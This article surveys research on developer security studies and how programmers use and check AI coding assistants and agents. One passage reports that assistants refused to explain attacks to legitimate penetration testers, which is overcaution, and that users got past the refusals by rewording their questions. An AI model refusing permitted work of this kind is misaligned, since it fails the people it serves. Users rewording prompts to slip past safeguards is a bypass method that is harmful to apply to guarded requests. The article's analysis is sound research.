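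Recruiting through GitHub brought in more professionals, and about three-quarters of the participants in the library experiment programmed for a living. However, the researchers emailed 52,448 invitations to get 256 participants, about one for every 200 invitations. The participants were unpaid and were more active on GitHub than the average person invited. They were probably more interested in programming than most developers, so others might have done worse.

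The tasks raise the problem of ecological validity that Fahl had studied with passwords. One participant in the 2016 experiment remarked "but for a real app, you should not do this!" and then used the insecure code anyway. Others recognised the security problem in the HTTPS task but abandoned it as too much work for a study. Such people might do better in their jobs, where they have more time and perhaps a colleague who checks their code. In the library experiment, however, the story about confiscated phones may have made participants more careful than usual. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to everyday programming. The differences between groups are more reliable because everyone in an experiment worked under the same artificial conditions. In the library experiment, though, uneven dropout weakens these comparisons.

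Fahl's group later compared places to recruit participants. For *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (2022), Harjot Kaur, Amft and colleagues identified popular recruitment platforms in 59 earlier papers and surveyed 706 people from six of those platforms. Participants from all six reported considerable experience of programming and security. The researchers recommended the freelance marketplace Upwork for studies in which people write code. For larger studies they suggested Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, with a preliminary survey to filter out unsuitable people. The comparison relies on participants' own accounts, which are a weak basis for choosing coders. In the library experiment, self-reported Python experience had not predicted whether people's code worked or was secure.

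Fahl's former co-author Matthew Smith was working on the same problem in Bonn. In *A Meta-Research Agenda for Recruitment and Study Design for Developer Studies*, Smith, Danilova and Naiakshina (2022) still listed as an open question whether computer science students can stand in for company developers. They also asked how much researchers need to pay participants, and whether they can break complex tasks into smaller ones to make recruitment easier. Mannat Kaur and colleagues found that researchers mostly recruited whoever was convenient, usually in the United States and Europe, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to programmers elsewhere.

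## AI assistants and the Hannover group's recent work

In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, about 70% of professional developers said they were using AI tools in their work or planning to. The best known were ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside the programmer's editor. Both are AI assistants, which use a large language model to write code or answer programming questions. In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) studied how software professionals used these tools when security mattered. Fahl is the last of the paper's 13 authors, who worked at universities and research centres in Europe and the United States. The project began at a 2023 research seminar that most of them attended.

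### AI assistants as a source of advice

The researchers treated AI assistants as a new source of advice because developers use them much like Stack Overflow, describing a problem, then pasting in and adapting the code they receive. The group's earlier experiments had shown that the source programmers consult affects the security of their code. Language models are also trained on public code and forum posts, including insecure ones, so an assistant may reproduce a flaw that has been on the web for years.

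The interviews supported this view. About half the participants used assistants instead of search engines and programming forums. One said that colleagues who used to ask "Have you Googled it?" now asked "Did you ask ChatGPT?"

A Stack Overflow page shows competing answers and readers' comments, whereas an AI assistant usually gives one answer, and participants complained that assistants sounded just as confident when they were wrong. But an assistant will explain its code on request, while code on a forum may come without an explanation. Interviews can't show which source leads to more secure programs, so Klemmer and colleagues called for experiments comparing assistants with Google and Stack Overflow, as the group's 2016 experiment had compared older sources.

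### The interviews and the Reddit posts

The team interviewed 27 people online between July 2023 and March 2024, for an average of 55 minutes each, and offered them $60. Twelve were freelancers from Upwork, which the group had recommended in its recruitment study. Another 12 came from the researchers' professional networks, and three were university students who also worked in industry. The participants included software engineers, team leads and penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

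The interviewees had worked in the industry for 14.6 years on average. They were also unusually confident, averaging 55.4 points on a questionnaire about confidence in secure programming, compared with 24.1 for the Upwork developers in the recruitment study. Developers like these should be the most likely to check AI-written code carefully, so the interviews probably overstate how carefully the profession as a whole checks it.

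To see whether the same attitudes appeared elsewhere, the researchers searched five programming and technology forums on Reddit and found 68 relevant threads and 122 relevant comments. Redditors also used assistants to write code and warned one another about its quality. The most common topic in the comments was whether AI would replace programmers. Only two threads and no comments were specifically about security, so the Reddit material supports the finding of general mistrust but provides almost no evidence about security.

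### Use despite mistrust

Most participants used the assistants every day, though most distrusted their output. Almost all used them to write code, and many also used them for security work, such as finding and repairing vulnerabilities. One used ChatGPT for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. He found the results imperfect but a solid start, and they sometimes included an attack he would have forgotten. Another participant tried the same thing, called the result a nightmare and did the work himself.

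Software engineers used AI for security tasks slightly more than security specialists did. The researchers suggest that specialists expect AI to do these tasks badly. Engineers may also have nobody else to ask. If so, the people least able to spot a bad answer would rely on AI most.

Participants mostly cited privacy as what held them back. They worried that code or company data they typed into a chatbot would leak or reappear in a later model's answers. Many therefore used code from the assistant without ever giving it their own. Employers' rules about AI also mainly concerned confidentiality, though about half of the participants said their company had no policy.

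Participants described checking AI-written code in up to three steps. Almost all read it first. Many then ran it and fixed what didn't work. After that, about half had a colleague review it, and many used software tests or automatic analysis tools. Some said the code went through the same process as human-written code.

However, most participants were looking mainly for code that didn't work, and one said he did not check security at all. Klemmer and colleagues concluded that participants used correctness as a stand-in for security. Correctness is a poor stand-in because an app can work while accepting every certificate, which is insecure.

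Some participants thought short pieces of code carried little risk. "Those are small functions; they don't have security concerns at all," one said. Small functions are easier to read, but a few lines of code can switch off certificate validation. An assistant can also invent the name of a software package. If an attacker publishes a malicious package under that name, one line of suggested code is enough to install it.

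Only a few participants had noticed security flaws in the code an assistant gave them. One said he found mistakes in most of its snippets, such as passwords stored without hashing, which a thief could read. Participants who noticed no flaws may have received better code or missed the flaws.

Participants expected to rely on AI more as it improved, including for security reviews and testing, and many thought their job would shift towards supervising it. Many expected better tools to improve security, while about half expected AI to harm it, some because other developers would trust the output blindly. Almost all agreed that the person who used AI-written code would be responsible if it caused a breach.

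### Recommendations

The paper advises developers to stay sceptical and to put AI-written code through the same reviews, tests and analysis as human code. When the first answer is poor, it suggests refining the request over several rounds by adding context or splitting the problem into smaller parts. It also recommends that companies decide case by case whether a project's security needs allow the use of AI, and that their policies cover code security as well as data confidentiality.

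The more consequential advice is for makers of AI assistants. Klemmer and colleagues argue that fixing security in the model would probably do the most good, because so many people use the same few tools, and they want makers to train models on safer code. This resembles the 2013 proposal to move certificate validation into Android. They also ask makers to reconsider their safeguards. Some assistants refused to explain an attack to a tester with a legitimate reason to ask, but participants got around the refusal by rewording the question, so the safeguard mostly just inconvenienced people.

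The main recommendation for researchers is to study chatbots as well as specialised coding tools. Every participant used ChatGPT and only 13 used Copilot, but earlier security research had concentrated on the specialised tools.

Fahl doesn't seem to have made any public comments of his own about AI-written code. The best guide to his views is this paper, whose recommendations he made with 12 co-authors.

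### Whether developers really check AI-written code

Klemmer and colleagues relied on what 27 participants said in interviews and did not examine the code those participants had accepted. They acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they checked code, or hidden their use of AI where their employer had banned it.

The paper points out that their accounts fit badly with earlier experiments. In one, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. The researchers concluded that software professionals overestimate how well they can judge an assistant's suggestions. That may be right, but the comparison is between different groups doing different work. According to Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, another of the experiments found only about 10%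 more security bugs among those using AI, and its participants were novices.

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a more direct observational study from Saarland University, compared pair programming, in which two people write code together at one computer, with programming alone with Copilot. The researchers gave 19 computer science students 45 minutes to fill in missing parts of a small password manager. Twelve worked in six pairs, and seven worked alone with Copilot while thinking aloud. The researchers then searched the recordings for episodes in which someone lacked a piece of knowledge and tried to get it, and classified how each one ended. An episode ended in "trust" if the person accepted a suggestion without fully understanding it. This was more than twice as common with Copilot as between two humans.

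In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), the computer scientist Sven Apel, whose team did the study, attributes the reduced scepticism to "a certain degree of complacency". There are other possible reasons. Developers have more reason to question a human partner, who can answer, than the version of Copilot in the study, which mainly offered suggestions to accept or reject and was awkward to question. People also voice fewer doubts when nobody is there to hear them, even if they have been told to think aloud.

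The result weakens the claim that developers treat AI-written code like human code, at least when they accept it. It doesn't show what happens later, when a colleague reviews the code or a test fails, and Klemmer's participants described these steps as part of their process. The students also didn't have to worry about later steps, because nobody was going to use their password manager. The study measured how knowledge passed between partners, so it doesn't establish whether the code they trusted was insecure.

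Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, came closer to a real test by comparing what professionals said about security with what they did. They interviewed 15 developers, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that, unlike a chatbot, can edit files and run commands itself. Participants chose from three ordinary tasks: adding a feature, starting a project or fixing a bug. The instructions did not mention security.

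Several participants had described careful habits. One said he treated the AI like a slightly junior colleague and read its code before running it. Yet at least 12 of the 14 left security out of their first request to the agent; the paper gives the number as 12 in one place and as all 14 in others. Only two participants uncovered a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change another person's profile by typing a different number. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one he had not thought of.

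This is the strongest evidence against taking the 2024 accounts at face value. The developers had just spent part of the session discussing security, which should have made them more alert than usual. But there were only 14 of them, and they had one to five years' experience, far less than most of Klemmer's participants. Ecological validity is again a problem. One participant was satisfied with the agent's output but added that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". A short session can't establish whether he would in fact have checked more carefully at work.

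### How secure the code is without a check

The 2024 interviews took place before coding agents were in common use. Participants typically asked for a few lines at a time, and many thought flaws were easy to see in so little code. An agent may write thousands of lines for one request, so the quality of the code before anyone reviews it matters more.

Wu, Ge and colleagues measured this in October 2026 in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six leading agents to write it again. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks, ranging from a single function to a large part of a program, which made 450 in all. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. The researchers then ran two sets of tests that the agents had not seen, one to check whether the software worked and the other to attack it.

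Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the tasks, and the worst did so on 16.4%. For every agent, at most about a third of the working solutions withstood the attacks. In one of the paper's examples, a program that unpacks archives can handle every ordinary file correctly but let a specially prepared one write outside the intended folder, a flaw that a developer who tests only ordinary files won't notice.

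Every task behind these figures came from a place where a serious flaw had already occurred, and the researchers favoured difficult cases when they chose the public vulnerabilities that make up most of the set. Most code is less risky, so the figures don't mean that three-quarters of everyday AI-written code is insecure. They are also not evidence that AI is worse than people, since human developers were not given the same tasks and the original software had been vulnerable too. Egli and Balebako found that studies comparing human and AI-written code contradict one another, partly because the people and the AI often receive different instructions.

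The benchmark does test the habit of judging security by whether the code works. These agents usually produced working code but rarely produced secure code. Klemmer and colleagues had warned that better code might make developers less careful, because they would see fewer of the errors that currently put them on their guard. The benchmark results suggest that the errors people notice can become rare while many security flaws remain.

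It also makes the advice to treat AI-written code like human code look incomplete. An ordinary review may be enough for a short function, but a whole program needs to be tested with attacks. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never got security right when it depended on an unstated rule, such as who may do what. The profile flaw in the study by Bappy and colleagues was of this kind. Developers can at least state such rules in the request, which takes little effort, but hardly any of the observed participants did so.

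### Other recent research

Most of the group's 2026 papers listed on CISPA's *Research Group Fahl* page are not about AI.

The group's work on open-source software continues the 2022 interviews in "Committed to Trust", which found that projects often trust contributors because of their earlier work. That trust is justified only if the contributors really did the work, but Git, the system most projects use to record changes, lets people enter any name and email address as the author. A dishonest newcomer can try to benefit from someone else's reputation this way. A 2025 paper by the group, with a title describing attribution as "critical but difficult", examined how projects on GitHub deal with this problem.

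In 2023, Jaron Mink, Harjot Kaur, Juliane Schmüser, Fahl and Acar published a study of why companies rarely defend their machine-learning systems against attack. An attacker might alter an image slightly so that a system misreads it, or extract private data the system was trained on. The team interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers and found that not knowing about such attacks, the usual explanation, was only part of the problem. Participants also struggled to judge whether their own systems were at risk, and their organisations rewarded other goals. The paper's title, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", quotes one of the participants.

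The group has also studied labels that mark images as AI-generated. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues, with Fahl as last author, released the work in 2025, and CISPA lists it among his 2026 conference papers. They held five focus groups and then surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. As intended, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI-generated images. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with such images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. People apparently took a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true, although the labels only show how an image was made. Browser designers have a similar problem, because visitors may take the absence of a warning to mean that a website is honest.

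The group has also studied the reliability of its own field. Two papers from 2025 cover transparency, meaning how much of their material and methods researchers share. One reviews current practice in usable privacy and security research, and the other reports researchers' views and recommendations. A 2026 position paper discusses whether human-centred security research has a replication crisis, in which researchers repeat published studies and fail to get the same results.

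The 2024 study of AI assistants illustrates both problems. Klemmer and colleagues published their interview questions, recruitment material and list of themes, so another team could repeat the interviews. They withheld the transcripts to protect the participants, so nobody outside the project can check how they interpreted the answers. They suggested repeating the study later to see whether developers' mistrust fades as the tools become familiar. If a new team got different answers, it would be hard to tell whether the original findings had been wrong or developers and their tools had changed.
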